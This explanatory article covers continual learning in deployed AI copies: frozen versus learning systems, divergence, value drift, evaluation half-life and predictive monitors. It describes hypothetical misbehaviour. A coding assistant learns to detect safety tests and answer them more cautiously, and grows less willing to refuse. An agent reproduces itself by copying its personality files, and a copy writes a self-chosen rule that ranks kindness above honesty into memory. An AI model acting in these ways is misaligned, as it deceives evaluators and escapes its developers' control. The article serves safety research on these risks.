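# Whether deployed AI copies should keep learning, and how the choice is governed

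## Frozen copies and the ways a deployed copy can learn

Continual learning is lasting change in an AI system's behaviour from experience it gains after release. A company that releases a model runs many copies of it at once, for different users and customers, and must decide whether those copies may change. It can freeze them all at the version it tested, or it can give them memory, retrain them on data from live use, or adapt each one to the person or firm it serves. The choice affects how useful the copies become, how much they come to differ, and whether anyone can check afterwards what a particular copy has learned.

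### One model, many copies

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A current model has billions of weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. The developer has the model predict text from a very large collection and adjusts the weights step by step to improve the predictions. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and saves the resulting weights as a checkpoint that can be tested, released or restored.

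Facts stored in a model's weights during training are available in every conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this parametric memory. Anything newer or more specific, such as a user's name or yesterday's sales figures, has to reach the model through its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The window has a fixed size, which Anthropic has put at about 200,000 tokens (roughly 500 pages) for some of its models and a million tokens for others.

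A session is one continuous exchange with a model, held in a single context window. The earlier turns stay in the window, so the tenth answer can depend on the first question. When the session ends, that text is gone unless the surrounding software has saved some of it. Memory is information that the software keeps outside the weights and reads back in later sessions.

In engineering, a "copy" is one running instance of a model together with any memory or adapter (a small set of added weights) attached to it. A company loads the same weights onto many servers and spreads requests among them, so two successive messages in one conversation can run on different machines. The machines also work on many conversations at once, and Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, points out that clusters of graphics processors often interweave the computations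 for different responses. No single machine is therefore a given user's assistant. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. This entity is close to a copy in the engineering sense.

If every user gets the same weights, the weights cannot be what makes a model respond differently to different users. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats this as a weakness for personalisation, because the same weights must serve millions of people with different histories and preferences and have no mechanism for telling them apart.

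### Four levels of learning

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployed systems by which part learns. Each system has an internal state z, which may include past inputs and outputs, memories and the weights. When an input x arrives, the system draws an output y at random from the distribution p(· | z, x), which gives the probability of each possible output given z and x. The same state and input can therefore produce differently worded answers. After each turn, an update mechanism computes a new state from z, x, y and any feedback r from the environment, such as a user's correction or a failed software test.

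One can split z into the weights θ, the stored memory m and the text c in the context window. The levels then differ in which of these can change:

- In a frozen system nothing changes. If z₀ is the state at release, then z = z₀ at every turn of every session, and the output distribution depends on x alone.
- In learning within a session (CL1 in the paper), c grows turn by turn and affects later answers. The end of the session clears it.
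- In learning through a store (CL2), the system also writes to m and can read from it in later sessions. The weights stay fixed.
- In learning by changing the weights (CL3), θ itself changes in response to experience after release, and the change carries over to later sessions.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the first two kinds of learning as already widely used. They describe changing the weights after release as a subject of research, though some companies already do it. A product can combine several levels. Their CL3 is slightly broader than its name suggests because it also covers changes to how a system connects its component models.

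A system with fixed weights can still learn if the text it reads changes. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by using tools, reads a relevant skill from its store, acts on it, and writes back a revised skill based on the result. When the same request comes in a week later, the model has the same weights but reads the revised skill. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) makes the point formally by writing the model's behaviour as π_θ(· | c), so that experience can affect a later answer only through the context c or the weights θ. In a system like the one in *Memento-Skills*, the store is a way of choosing what goes into c.

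Learning through text in the context requires no training, so an agent can use today's experience on its next task, but the context window can hold only a limited amount of experience. When the space for past episodes ran out, Mirtaheri and colleagues tried either dropping the oldest episodes or adding no new ones. Learning through weight updates uses none of the window, but it takes more computation, and an update that helps with one task can make the model worse at others.

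Writers use "frozen" in more than one way. In *Memento-Skills*, a frozen model is one with fixed weights, regardless of any memory attached to it. For Pacchiardi and colleagues, a frozen system does not adapt even between turns, so no ordinary chatbot counts as frozen. Here, a frozen copy is one whose weights do not change and which carries nothing over between sessions. It can use the earlier part of a conversation, but it starts every new session from z₀.

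Learning within a session is a borderline case of continual learning because it may not last beyond the session. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses persistence as the test for learning after release. A system that searches longer or samples more answers may do better on one query, but it is usually unchanged afterwards. A ten-minute chat also leaves the system unchanged. An agent that works for several weeks in one session is harder to classify, because in practice it may resemble an agent with memory.

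### Fine-tuning, adapters and rollback

Pacchiardi and colleagues are concerned with continuous, automatic adaptation, so they leave out two other ways a released model can change: one-off fine-tuning that a user starts, and new versions from the developer. A comparison of a company's options has to include both. An app may behave differently in June than it did in March, and a new release can cause that as easily as retraining on live use.

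Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data. A law firm, for example, might supply a few thousand of its contracts with its lawyers' comments. Fine-tuning can change every weight, which produces a new checkpoint as large as the original. A company that did this separately for a thousand customers would have to store and run a thousand full models.

An adapter avoids most of that expense. It is a small set of weights trained for one user, customer or task and added to an unchanged base model. The common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), works on the matrices, or large tables of numbers, that make up the model. For a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, training leaves W unchanged and fits two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 32 columns and A with 32 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while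 A and B together hold about 262,000, or 1.6 percent as many. Mirtaheri and colleagues used adapters of this rank, 32, on a model with nine billion weights. An agent can specialise in one code repository or database this way while the base model stays the same for every other customer.

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier saved state. An operator can roll back an adapter by detaching it or loading an earlier version. Reversing full retraining requires the old checkpoint, and reversing changes to a memory store requires dated backups or a record of which entries to delete. In each case the operator needs to know roughly when the trouble began. Rollback also discards anything useful the system has learned since that state was saved.

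### Who shares an update, who can read it, and how far it can go

The level of learning only partly describes how a deployed copy learns. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* draws three further distinctions, all matters of degree.

The ways a deployed copy can learn differ in who shares an update. A preference that one user states may affect only that user's copy. A company's coding agents may read and write one file of notes, so that a lesson from one employee's session reaches the others. A developer may retrain the model on everybody's conversations and send the new weights to every copy. Learning within a session is naturally individual, but Pacchiardi and colleagues note that memory stores and weight changes can be either separate for each user or central.

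The ways a copy can learn also differ in whether a person can read the update. Someone can open a text memory, find the line "prefers short answers" and delete it. A change to the weights is a long list of slightly different numbers, and working out what it does takes testing or specialised analysis. Some memory stores hold numerical vectors instead of text, though, and researchers can partly interpret some changes to weights. Even a readable update may not show how the model will behave, such as whether "prefers short answers" will lead it to leave out a safety warning.

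The last is whether anything bounds the update. The essay calls updates unbounded if the system can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint the developer tested before release. A page of notes that the software clears every month is tightly bounded, but weights that train on live use for years without being reset to an earlier version are not. Limiting an update's size does not by itself limit its effect, because a short instruction or a small adapter can change many answers. The essay considers the risks much more severe when updates are both unbounded and unreadable, and it lists opaque memories shared by many copies as a further danger. These arguments are about systems that mostly do not exist yet.

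### Two copies after three months

Suppose two copies of one assistant, A and B, start from the same checkpoint on the same day. A serves an auditor who corrects unsupported figures and wants the risks first. B serves a start-up founder who likes encouragement and gives cheerful answers high ratings. After three months, a tester opens a new session with each copy and asks whether to put half their savings into one company's shares. At release, 90 percent of the assistant's answers to this question advised against it.

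| Kind of learning | What each copy brings to the new session | Answers to the question | How to undo the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or within a session only | The release weights and nothing else | Both still advise against it 90 percent of the time | Nothing to undo |
| A separate store for each user | The release weights and notes about its own user | A may lead with the risks, and B with encouragement | Correct or delete the notes |
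| A separate adapter for each user | The release weights and an adapter trained on its own user's sessions | They may differ here, and also on subjects neither user ever raised | Detach the adapters |
| Shared retraining on all users | One new set of weights | The same rate from both, but perhaps no longer 90 percent | Restore the old checkpoint for everyone |

The tester has to compare many answers from each copy. If both copies warn 90 percent of the time, even ten tries with each could easily produce ten warnings from A and eight from B with no learning at all. The tester also has to ask the question in a new session. At the end of one of the founder's long conversations, even a frozen copy might answer in the founder's favoured tone, because the conversation would still be in its context window.

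Two things can go wrong in this example. Divergence is the growth of behavioural differences between copies that began identical. Here it means that p(· | z, x) is no longer the same for A and B. Value drift is gradual change in what a system tends to favour, refuse or pursue. Pacchiardi and colleagues would class it as a change in propensities, which they separate from capabilities, or what a system can do. Shared retraining removes the divergence but still allows drift, because A and B may both have moved away from the assistant that the company released. Comparing the copies with each other would miss this, so the tester needs the original checkpoint or a record of its answers.

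### What freezing provides

When a released model is frozen, every user who sends the same input gets the same distribution of answers, and that distribution stays the same over time. Pacchiardi and colleagues call these properties user invariance and temporal invariance, and testing before release relies on both.

Some developers promise in writing not to change a released model's weights. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that each model identifier refers to one version, whose weights and configuration the company does not update, and that an updated version gets a new identifier. The page also warns that the software around the model, including safety classifiers and the logic that samples outputs, can change and occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

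The differences are not always minor. Anthropic runs its models on three makes of chip and holds them to what it calls "strict equivalence standards", but InfoQ (2025) reported that bugs in the summer of 2025 had affected some requests, in one case for almost two weeks. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of them to the weights. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug had repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour, and a new standing instruction had limited the length of answers. Because the changes reached different groups of users on different dates, they looked together like a broad, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic's tests did not at first reproduce.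 Anthropic had reversed two of the changes and fixed the bug by April 20.

Freezing a system therefore takes more than freezing its weights. The company also has to keep the standing instructions, settings and session handling constant, and ensure that its different chips produce equivalent results. If it does, any two users who type the same words into a new session have the same chance of getting any given answer, and that chance will be the same a year later.

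## The arguments for freezing and for letting copies learn

A copy that never changes is also no better at a user's work after a year than it was on the first day. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) called the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck to AI that could do most human jobs. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested the problem might not be so hard.

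### What a copy could gain

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's usual example of learning on the job is his video editors, who learn over many months what the audience likes and which trade-offs he prefers. In a February 2026 interview with Amodei, Patel described asking models to find the best clips in a transcript. The models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, but he couldn't keep helping them improve as he could with an employee.

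Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. They can follow a conversation, learn within it, and use a diary to catch up the next morning. Knoche thinks that learning in the weights could do more for a firm than any diary. A company might pay for a model that trains continually on its code, internal documents and staff messages, until it has more institutional context than any one employee. Such a model could be worth a lot, since senior engineers cost over $200,000 a year. But it would be expensive to run, because providers save money by putting many users' requests through the same weights in one batch. Knoche expects ordinary chat products to keep fixed weights for some time.

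Gwern (2025), in *Guardian Angels*, argues for fitting a model to a single person. The model would emulate its user's personality, values and preferences, and produce the sort of work the user would have, but better. The user would decide what was worth doing, like the board of a company, and leave the rest to many instances of the model. Someone who acts on another person's behalf may have different aims, which economists call the principal-agent problem, and Gwern would address this by making the two as alike as possible. The model would also screen incoming messages for fraud and propaganda. An instruction hidden in an email might hijack a general-purpose assistant, but obeying it would make no sense for a model built to be one particular person.

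Gwern argues that prompting a frozen model cannot achieve this, because of how companies train chatbots and the limits on what fixed weights can do with a long context. The model would have to keep training as it reads, and ask its user about what it does not yet know. Gwern rates the proposal only "possible" on a personal certainty scale, and accepts that such models would not solve the larger problem of aligning AI with human interests. The promise of loyalty also depends on how well the emulation works. A model that had learned most of a user's priorities and guessed the rest would also act on its guesses, in a voice familiar to the user. The proposal also deliberately gives up user invariance, so tests of one person's model would reveal little about another's.

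Learning could also shorten the time between finding a fault and fixing it. When users discover that a frozen model mishandles an unforeseen situation, the developer can add a line to its standing instructions, or train a new version and release it later. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a developer could instead retrain a learning copy on the failure soon after it appears, and that this might be a more robust fix than another instruction. But the essay warns that a method for teaching skills may not work for teaching good conduct. The process that lets a copy learn corrections would also let it learn everything else it picks up.

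If copies keep their memories as text, a monitor (a person or another model that checks the system's work) can read them alongside the model's written reasoning and actions. A record of past work might also help a copy explain what it did. At least at OpenAI, the software removes a model's earlier reasoning from the context once it has answered, so a model that is later asked to admit to a shortcut may no longer have the evidence. One reader of the essay suggested that what an agent chooses to remember might show its values better than its answers do, because the choice is harder to fake.

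This argument assumes that the memories are complete and honest and that somebody has time to read them. It is also a stronger argument for text over other kinds of memory than for learning over freezing, since a frozen copy has no history to inspect.

### Training on whatever the job rewards

The same essay gives the fullest case against letting copies learn freely. Before release, the developer controls the training data and can remove exercises that reward bad behaviour and include enough examples of good conduct to keep the model behaving well. A copy whose weights keep changing after release trains on whatever work its users give it. In effect, it goes through another phase of training with success at the job as the new objective, and it will probably become more like an agent that scores well on it.

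Some jobs reward bad habits. The essay points out that people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people in sales often become better at manipulation. It also cites Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. Many jobs last for weeks, which may add pressure to choose actions purely by their results.

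Besides a job with bad incentives, the argument requires three conditions. First, the copy must learn from the result without any check on how it got there. Second, the lesson must spread beyond the task. If a model that learns to pad one firm's invoices becomes generally dishonest, it is a problem for everyone it serves, not just that firm's clients. Fine-tuning experiments have found spillovers of this kind, though researchers cannot yet predict well when they will occur. Third, the new training must outweigh the old.

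Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues that enough further learning will dilute away the good character a system got from its original training. In his view, a system that keeps learning indefinitely needs some measure of success to keep it on track, and the accumulating updates eventually make up nearly all of its training.

In a simple model, the conclusion depends on whether the developer keeps adding character training. Let D be the amount of original training that supports good character, and suppose that live work adds r units of new training each month. After t months, the original training makes up D/(D + rt) of the total, which falls towards zero. If the developer reserves a fixed fraction f of the new training for character, the share of character training becomes (D + frt)/(D + rt), which tends towards f. With f at 5 percent, character training never falls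 below 5 percent of the total, however long the copy works.

A share of the data is not the same as a share of the influence, and the model does not establish how large f would need to be. But it does show that dilution results from leaving out character training. The essay similarly suggests that a developer could give an AI model a small dose of character training each day before putting it back to work, as in a protocol that Jackson and colleagues described in 2026. Other critics of Byrnes reply that people interpret new experience through the values they already hold, which often strengthens those values. For example, an honest copy might learn from a sales job how to sell honestly.

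### Reflection that outlasts the session

A copy's aims could also change without any bad training data. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term value systematisation for a process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Ngo's main example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring mainly about maximising welfare. The result may be admirable, as when someone extends moral concern to animals, or atrocious, as when someone concludes that mass killing would be justified because it would end suffering.

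For this to change a deployed copy, the copy must reflect on its highest goals as well as on its plans for achieving them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the step from one to the other is fairly natural, because an agent that asks whether a sub-goal is worth pursuing is already questioning goals. The essay lists several things that might take the questioning further:

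- Goals can conflict. An assistant that is meant to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where it cannot be all three, and may settle the matter by ranking them.
- Developers may encourage reflection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, its statement of how the model should think and behave, expresses the hope that Claude will examine its core values and find that it endorses them.
- An agent may face situations in which people have no settled preferences, so that it has to work out what they would want.
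- An agent may change its mind about what exists. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity consists only in psychological continuity, and argued from this that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future while being indifferent to other people's. An AI that valued conscious welfare and then decided that consciousness was an illusion would have to rethink what it valued.

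Memory matters because it can make an assistant's decision last beyond one session. Suppose an assistant has to give a customer bad news and decides that kindness should outrank honesty. If the copy is frozen, that decision disappears when the session ends, but a copy that can write to memory may save it as a rule and apply it in a thousand later conversations, including some in which the developer would have wanted the opposite. If copies share a memory store, the rule could also reach the others.

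Critics can dispute several steps in this argument. A copy might reflect only on strategy and leave its instructions alone, particularly if its developer has trained it to accept correction. It would have less reason to reflect if one goal clearly outranked the rest than if several conflicted. It might also reflect deeply and reaffirm what it started with, which the essay describes as the hoped-for result of good character training. And if both the reasoning and the memory are in plain language, a monitor has a chance to catch the rule about kindness before it does much harm.

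According to the essay, such change is not always bad. An agent that meets new moral questions will have to refine its values somehow, and people have often improved theirs by reflecting on them. The worry is that nobody can yet predict where the process will lead. This argument is more speculative than the one about training data because it relies on human moral psychology and on reasoning about what agents would find useful.

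### Safety training that no longer comes last

The developer of a frozen model trains it to be capable, then trains it to behave safely, then tests it, and the weights do not change afterwards. The essay calls this the last-mover advantage of safety work. If a copy keeps learning, later lessons can undo earlier ones.

The AI researcher Stephanie Chan has raised the same concern outside the series. The abstract of Chan's 2025 keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, describes the benefits of learning agents as endless, but adds that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single, unchanging base model. Chan repeated the warning in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, at a machine-learning conference in 2026.

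Knoche explains how a safeguard might fail even if nobody attacks it. Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests as the model understands them at the time. If it later learns a new idea of what counts as deception or harm, the refusal may no longer apply. A model that reliably declines to help with "deceiving customers" might comply after months in a marketing department have taught it to see the same request as "managing expectations". This would happen only if learning changed the model's concepts, which a note about a user's favourite format is unlikely to do.

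Learning also makes copies harder to test. Auditors can put a frozen model through thousands of scenarios with automated tools such as Petri. To test a copy with months of memories, they would need a test version with similar memories, and an invented history may lack the chains of cause and effect that build up in real work. Auditors could test copies at intervals after release, but this is expensive. The essay expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests would be good enough for copies that learn only through text and within limits.

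Another safeguard is to remove dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons, from the data a model first trains on. A copy that learns after release could pick up the missing knowledge. Companies that let customers fine-tune a model can scan the whole training file first, but an attacker could feed a learning copy one harmless-looking piece at a time. Learning weakens this safeguard less if the model can already search the web. Filtering the original data can still shape a model's early concepts and habits, and a company could filter again as the copy learns. This would work best with memories stored as text, because the filter could check what the copy had kept.

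Continual learning stops the developer from doing safety work last only if updates take effect before anyone checks them. Suppose a copy's weights change every day and a full audit takes two weeks. The version in use will always be about two weeks ahead of the latest audited version. If the company instead tests updates in batches and releases one every two weeks, safety work comes last again, but users get a series of frozen models rather than one that learns daily. According to the essay, companies might do something like this with their most powerful learning systems, keeping them in-house and releasing tested snapshots.

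### Whether the weights have to change

Most of these dangers shrink if copies can learn what they need through text, and Amodei thinks this may be possible. In the interview with Patel, he described learning in context as like human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". He said that this, together with the broad knowledge models get from training, might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He added that Anthropic was also working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He has also suggested that not letting AI systems learn continually might be one way to keep them safe.

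Amodei's main evidence came from programming, where engineers at Anthropic rarely complain that Claude has not spent a year at the company, because it can read the relevant code at the start of a task. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code records most of what a newcomer needs to know. Amodei thought this supported his own view, since if reading the code replaces six months of settling in, the context window has substituted for learning on the job. They disagree partly about how much of the knowledge needed in other jobs is written down, or could be. For the video editor, Amodei imagined a model that would watch the old interviews, study the history of edits, read the audience's reactions and question the staff.

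The limited capacity of a model's context is also a problem. Amodei estimated that a person would take days or weeks to read a million words, which is about 67 hours at 250 words a minute. Six months of full-time work is around 1,000 hours, or fifteen times as long. Patel doubted that models could use contexts of 10 million or 100 million tokens well, because people report that quality declines as contexts grow. Amodei called this an engineering problem. Developers have to train models on longer texts and find room in the chips' memory for the intermediate results that the model stores for every token. He guessed that an AI editor as good as a human with six months' experience was one to three years away.

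Byrnes has a more demanding kind of learning in mind. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes him describing open-ended continual learning as what humanity did "between 30000 BC and today", inventing new fields and then building further fields on them. He doubts that language models can do this at all, and argues that if they can, it will require repeated changes to their weights. He says no set of notes could turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert overnight.

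To show why, Byrnes imagines a model whose training data contain nothing about linear algebra, with a linear algebra textbook in its context window. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the book. Concepts in linear algebra build on one another, so eigenvectors make no sense without matrices. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and Byrnes thinks that this is too few steps to build up the later concepts from scratch. A student who spends months on the book changes her brain, so that the early chapters become obvious and the later ones readable. The model's weights stay the same as it reads, and any notes it writes only add more text to its context window.

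One critic answered that a model can write out its conclusions and read them back. An insight that took all the layers to reach then becomes an input to the first layer at the next step, and training could teach a model to write explanations that suit it particularly well. Byrnes replied that even the best page can't explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a reader who lacks all the concepts they build on. Nobody has run the experiment as he describes it, though models trained only on text from before a certain date would offer a way to try.

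Knoche describes a test in which researchers gave a model two little-known languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that learned only in context lost much of the first language after it was given the second. A version that also updated some of its weights as it read, at several different speeds, kept nearly as much as a model that had studied one language alone. This supports learning in the weights for large bodies of unfamiliar material. However, the test used a model with only about eight billion weights, and it is weak evidence of how much a large model can learn about one office from a good set of notes.

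Amodei and Byrnes could both be right about the cases that concern them most. Byrnes accepts that long contexts might match what a group of geniuses could do in a very short time, but denies that they could match what the group could do in a century. A company deciding whether to let its released copies learn is mostly thinking about jobs such as video editing, where the new knowledge fits into concepts the model already has. Byrnes's argument has less force for those jobs than for systems meant to do original research for years without outside help.

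### Readable learning with limits

The LessWrong series takes a position between freezing copies and letting them learn without restriction. It favors learning through text that people can read, edit and delete, with limits on how far a copy can move from the version that the developer tested. Its example to follow is Claude Code, which keeps notes in ordinary files. The series concedes that some learning will work better in the weights, and it expresses the hope that companies will not offer the public agents with unbounded updates.

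Engineers can also debug text, and a company that releases a new model can give it the old notes, while changes to the old weights may be useless. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if a better model arrives every few months, anyone who has trained personal knowledge into the weights must either start again or stay a version behind. A weakness of text is that files are easy to copy. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a scenario in which an agent reproduces itself by copying the files that define its personality, without needing to steal any weights.

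The authors think companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents with unbounded, unreadable updates to the public, especially if readable methods turn out to be good enough for most office jobs. But once continual learning is common, the authors expect someone to release an open model with unbounded updates. If it is much more capable than the restricted products, competition may lead companies to drop limits they would have preferred to keep. The size of that gap depends on whether ordinary jobs need learning in the weights. If Amodei is right that they don't, a company gives up little by keeping its copies' learning in text, but if they do, it will lose customers by being cautious.

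Early choices might make the restricted approach last longer. Developers who build tools around readable notes would have to replace those tools to switch, so another method would have to be clearly better to justify the change.

### What ten researchers thought

Ten AI safety researchers also answered a questionnaire for the series, based on an earlier draft of its arguments. One asked for their answers not to be published, and four of the other nine stayed anonymous. The five named respondents included staff at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as well as two doctoral students. Every question was optional, so some results rest on only six or seven answers.

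The respondents disagreed on most questions. Their answers all fell on the same side of the midpoint for only three of the 18 questions with numerical answers. Everyone rated the survey's definition of continual learning at least five out of ten, expected such learning to give attackers more ways to corrupt a model through training, and thought further work to clarify the subject would be valuable. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart.

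| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Will agents that learn continually be widespread within three years? | Five of seven put the chance below 50 percent |
| Will the first AI able to do most of the world's full-time jobs, or work earning over half its wages, be a continual learner? | Four of six put the chance above 50 percent |
| Will continual learners based on language models reflect on their goals? | Eight of nine expected it |
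| Will reflection significantly change the goals of early systems of that power? | Three of seven expected it |

The last two rows relate to value systematisation. Most respondents accepted that copies would reflect, but fewer than half of those who answered expected reflection to change much. Respondents also doubted that researchers could steer the field towards safer forms of learning. One argued that a few safety researchers are unlikely to make the difference, because one method either works better or does not, and enough people are looking for it. The proposals were revised afterwards, so these doubts may not apply to the final version.

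Numbers this small are very weak evidence. Even if the seven people who answered the question about changed goals had been a random sample of experts, a result of three in seven would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 10 to 82 percent. But the authors chose whom to ask, and one respondent, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, had written an article that their essay relies on. The authors called the survey "fairly low-effort".

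## The theory of how copies diverge and why tests go out of date

Tests before release measure a copy as it is on its first day. In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the AI safety researcher Fazl Barez uses an imagined coding assistant called CodeBot to show how the results can go out of date. Evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, has limited ability to exploit known software flaws, and writes secure code by default. It passes and is released, and from then on its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

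Barez describes three ways CodeBot could change over six months. It could learn about hacking techniques from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons, and so become more capable than the version that passed its safety tests. It could also become less inclined to refuse. Many users who object to a refusal have a good reason, such as testing their own company's defences, so a system that learns from user satisfaction will usually be rewarded for giving way. CodeBot could also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of a safety test and answer them more cautiously, which would make new test results misleading as well as old ones.

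Barez says that an evaluation of such a system has a "half-life", but gives no estimate of it. CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the arguments that follow are also theoretical. Those arguments depend on how fast small differences between copies grow and how many stable forms a copy can settle into. Researchers have done very little to measure either in deployed systems.

### Testing the path a copy takes

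Barez also co-wrote *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, in which Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that testers study trajectories, the paths that a copy's behaviour takes as it learns. Testing a system after every update would be ideal, but they consider this infeasible when copies update often and separately for each user. They describe a copy's behaviour after turn t of session s by a profile b of its capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). Ordinary testing measures the profile at release, b₀. Testers would also need to know which other profiles a copy could reach, and which one a particular copy is heading towards.

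To map the possible profiles, testers would build "trajectory elicitation sandboxes", controlled environments in which many copies go through long series of sessions before release. The testers could write the inputs themselves, including attacks, or let a copy choose its own next task. They could also simulate users who react to the copy's answers, because a copy influences what it later learns from. If a copy flatters the start-up founder of the earlier example, the founder may ask for more reassurance, which teaches it to flatter more. At intervals the testers would pause learning and give each copy a set of ordinary tests. They could then estimate how often typical use produces an unsafe copy, and how much effort an attacker would need to produce one.

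The same paths would provide training data for a predictive monitor, a program that forecasts a copy's later profile from its current state and likely next inputs. The testers might know each sandbox copy's state at session 20, everything that happened in the next ten sessions, and its measured profile at session 30. A monitor trained on many such examples could watch the copies in use, so that the developer could step in before one went wrong. It should also report how uncertain its forecasts are, and raise an alarm when a copy becomes harder to predict or its inputs look like an attack. As a small precedent, Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues (2025) that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context.

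A monitor would need to see a copy's memories as well as its weights and standing instructions. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), agents that received another agent's memory and conversation history behaved like that agent, even though they kept their own persona instructions.

### When small differences grow

Forecasting works if copies in similar states that receive similar inputs go on to behave similarly, but a chaotic system amplifies small differences. Meteorologists understand the equations of the weather well, yet tiny measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless. Pacchiardi and colleagues think learning copies may have the same problem, because reading a context, managing a memory store and updating weights all involve complicated nonlinear functions. Randomness in the updates would not remove the problem, since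 random systems can amplify small differences too.

Copies ordinarily diverge because they have different experiences, as an auditor's copy and a founder's copy do, and a good monitor might predict how they will come to differ. If learning were chaotic, even two founders who had almost the same conversations with their copies could end up with very different copies.

The Lyapunov exponent, Λ, measures how fast such differences grow. If two states start a small distance δ apart, the distance after n steps is roughly δe^(Λn), so it reaches 1 after about ln(1/δ)/Λ steps (Farid, 2026, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*).

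As an illustration, let a distance of 1 mean that one copy's behaviour is no guide to the other's. Suppose that testers can measure a copy's state to within 0.001, and that the error grows by a factor of e^0.1, or about 10.5 percent, in each session. It reaches 1 after

ln(1,000)/0.1 ≈ 69 sessions,

which is about 14 weeks for someone who opens one session every working day. If the testers measure the state ten times more precisely, the forecast lasts for 92 sessions, only 23 more. Every further tenfold improvement adds the same 23. Halving the growth rate to 0.05 would double the original 69 sessions to 138, so a design that slows the growth can be worth more than a much better measurement.

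These numbers are invented. Farid notes that nobody has measured the exponent even for a language model generating text, which is simpler than learning over many sessions. The growth may also not be smooth. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside a model with 1.5 billion weights, and compared the answers with randomness turned off. In about 90 percent of pairs, the two answers were identical until a single token differed, and then they quickly diverged. Because the distance grew in jumps, the researchers could not estimate a reliable exponent. If learning copies behave like this, one could look unchanged for 60 sessions and then change abruptly.

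Some evidence comes from groups of models. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five AI agents discuss policy questions for 20 rounds. When the researchers removed all randomness and repeated a discussion exactly, the result was identical. When they reworded the question without changing its meaning, the committees' preferences drifted apart and the final decision often changed. Committees built on commercial models drifted apart even when the wording stayed the same. In one scenario, the distance between these repeated runs grew at fitted rates of 0.022 to 0.095 per round, depending on the committee's make-up. At the top rate, the distance would grow about fivefold between rounds 3 and 20. That rate is close to the 0.1 in the illustration, but a round of discussion is not a session of learning,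 and the researchers do not claim to have proved chaos.

In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) later looked for the points where such discussions split. They disturbed a model's internal numbers when its two likeliest next tokens were nearly tied. The text changed within ten tokens in 604 of these 5,120 trials, but in none of the 2,560 trials where one token was clearly ahead. They followed 15 of the altered discussions to the end, and three reached a different decision. Because the researchers selected these 15 cases, the result doesn't estimate how often decisions change. But it does show that a copy can be unstable even if a developer can replay its history exactly.

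### More than one place to settle

A copy might also have several stable end states, called attractors. A marble on a surface with two hollows rolls into one or the other depending on where it starts, so someone who releases a hundred marbles on the left side will find only the left hollow. Similarly, every copy in a sandbox might settle into careful, polite behaviour, while some rare series of sessions could lead to a different end state that no tester has seen.

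Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest how this could happen at each level of learning. Training can settle on many different sets of weights. In a memory store, existing notes influence what the system retrieves, and so what it writes next. Within a session, a long conversation can lock in a way of behaving. Random variation may move a copy out of a weakly stable state, but users can make that state more stable by rewarding the associated behaviour.

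*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence for locking in. The researchers gave models conversations made up of similar questions. On one set of questions designed to test refusal, three open models refused 90 percent of the time if they had refused the previous question, and 33 percent of the time if they had not. Neighbouring questions were alike, which could account for some of this persistence. The effect weakened when the researchers shuffled the topics.

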